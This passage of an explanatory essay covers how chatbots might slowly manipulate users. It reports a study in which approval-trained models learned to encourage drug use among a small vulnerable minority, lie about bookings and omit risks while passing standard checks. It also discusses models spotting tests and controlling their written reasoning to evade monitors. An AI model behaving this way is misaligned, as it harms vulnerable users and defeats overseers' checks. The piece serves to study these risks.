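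The test also needs a manageable sample. To distinguish a model that proposes another scene 20% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time, by the usual statistical standards, a tester needs about 200 moments from each when it could propose one, taken from separate simulated users. That is far fewer than the 39,000 real people per group in the earlier calculation about sleep. The test would show how strongly the chatbot pushes users to continue, but the provider would still need real users to find out how much sleep they lose as a result.

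### Training on simulated approval

This kind of test needs the right simulated users, because a model can learn to behave badly toward only a few of its users. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training.

The researchers generated thousands of opening situations, such as a user who tells a chatbot therapist that he is tempted by drugs. The chatbot replied, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the reply. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the whole cycle with the updated version. They did this in four settings:

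| Setting | Turns | What the user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | 2 | A request for a ticket, which a hidden error prevents | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | 2 | Doubts about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks |
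| Politics | 1 | A political opinion | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people value an honest therapist. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which most users rewarded good advice and a minority rewarded encouragement. The minority's background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

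Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their drug use or other harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training reinforces this behaviour because treating the two groups differently earns the highest total reward. The chatbot still found a way to tell the groups apart when the researchers removed the word "gullible" or similar hints.

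The drinking user could easily belong to such a minority, since he rates the chatbot's replies before he feels the harm. Williams and colleagues list this short-sightedness as one reason real ratings could be misleading feedback for a model.

### Why the usual checks missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their harmful models with standard measures of sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and toxic language. The scores often did not rise, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. The therapy model trained with 2% of users rewarding bad behaviour scored the same as the original model.

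This is what we would expect if the model misbehaves only with certain people. A test with 50 simulated users drawn at random from the same population would have a 36% chance of including none of the 2%. A larger sample helps only if it includes the right kind of person, and an outside tester wouldn't know what kind that was. Williams and colleagues argue that a reliable check has to use examples like those in the training data, which normally only the developer has.

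They also tried two ways to prevent the problem. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data, they did little to reduce the harm, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those scores would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about tickets, which users would have discovered anyway, and instead learned to discourage people from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini could recognise open encouragement of drug use but was much less reliable at detecting this kind of nudge. Similarly, a filter might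 remove "Have another drink" from a chatbot's training data but miss "You've earned it".

No real person gave a rating or took a drug in the experiment, and the conversations lasted one or two turns, so they can't show how influence builds up over months. The researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, but it was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. They also concede that the advice setting is unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action then had a good experience. However, they found the same general pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

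Evidence from real users supports part of the mechanism. In another 2024 study, which Williams and colleagues cite, models trained on people's judgments learned to convince them that wrong answers were right. The flattering GPT-4o update suggested that user ratings could contribute to a similar problem in a released product. Users also rate potentially distorting conversations higher, which suggests that the incentive persists. None of this shows a deployed chatbot singling out a vulnerable minority of users, as the model in Williams and colleagues' experiment did.

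A provider could test directly whether a chatbot adapts to individual users in harmful ways by giving it the same messages from two versions of a man who drinks. In one version, the chatbot's memory would record that he likes reassurance, and in the other that he prefers blunt advice. If the chatbot approved of his third drink only in the first version, that would be a harmful adaptation, whatever its average score.

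### When a model recognises a test

All of these tests rely on the chatbot behaving the same way with a simulated novelist as with a real one. That is a reasonable assumption for a side effect and usually for a learned habit, though a habit that depends on details of the user may not appear if the simulation lacks them. The assumption is much weaker for a model that deliberately hides its aim, because if it recognised a test, it could tell the simulated novelist to go to bed and still keep the real one awake.

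Models now suspect that they are being tested, and some write this down. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI lists the same problem among the limits of its Astra tests, and cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

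A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, and its suspicion isn't a sign of a hidden aim. But the suspicion makes a good score weaker evidence than it used to be. Long tests of slow influence may be especially easy to recognise, since a simulated user who mentions bedtime in 60 sessions in a row could seem artificial.

Some tests avoid simulated users by starting from conversations that have already gone wrong. OpenAI said in 2025 that its offline tests typically used very long conversations in which past models had behaved badly. The tests measure whether the new model continues that behaviour. This is useful for the late-night user, whose chatbot may copy its own earlier nudges, but it doesn't show whether the new model would have started the behaviour itself.

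A provider can also compare its tests with real use. Suppose a chatbot proposes another scene after 5% of simulated mentions of bedtime but after 30% of real ones. The test would then be misleading, either because the model recognised it as a test or because real novelists talk differently from simulated ones. The provider could work on the behaviour without knowing which explanation was right, and the comparison requires only totals. Outsiders have less information about real use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, notes that little is known about how chatbots behave with hundreds of millions of people, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic.

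### What written reasoning can reveal

Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a provider can read it. If the novelist's chatbot wrote in its reasoning that she would be easier to influence when tired, that would be strong evidence of a deliberate aim. The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence that the chatbot has no such aim.

OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so they are evidence of what Astra is able to do. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra respects safety limits better than Sol does. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling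 its written reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Nobody has shown that Astra or Mythos 5.1 uses this ability to hide a plan against its users.

Written reasoning can mislead even when the model has no hidden aim. Williams and colleagues asked one of their therapy models to reason before it replied, and it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning and suggest that training on approval distorted both the model's replies and its justifications for them. Similarly, a chatbot might reason that the drinking user has had a hard day and that a glass of wine will help him relax, and a reviewer would probably mistake this for kindness.

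A model could also deliberately influence a user's sleep without a six-month plan. If it had the same preference every night, it could nudge the user the same way every night without any memory of the evening before. The provider might then find only a short, harmless-looking thought about finishing the chapter.

AI control protocols are sets of safeguards meant to hold even if the AI is working against its overseers. They don't fill this gap, because they mainly check actions within a task, and slow influence may involve no decisive action. For instance, OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, but a chatbot can suggest one more scene without using tools.
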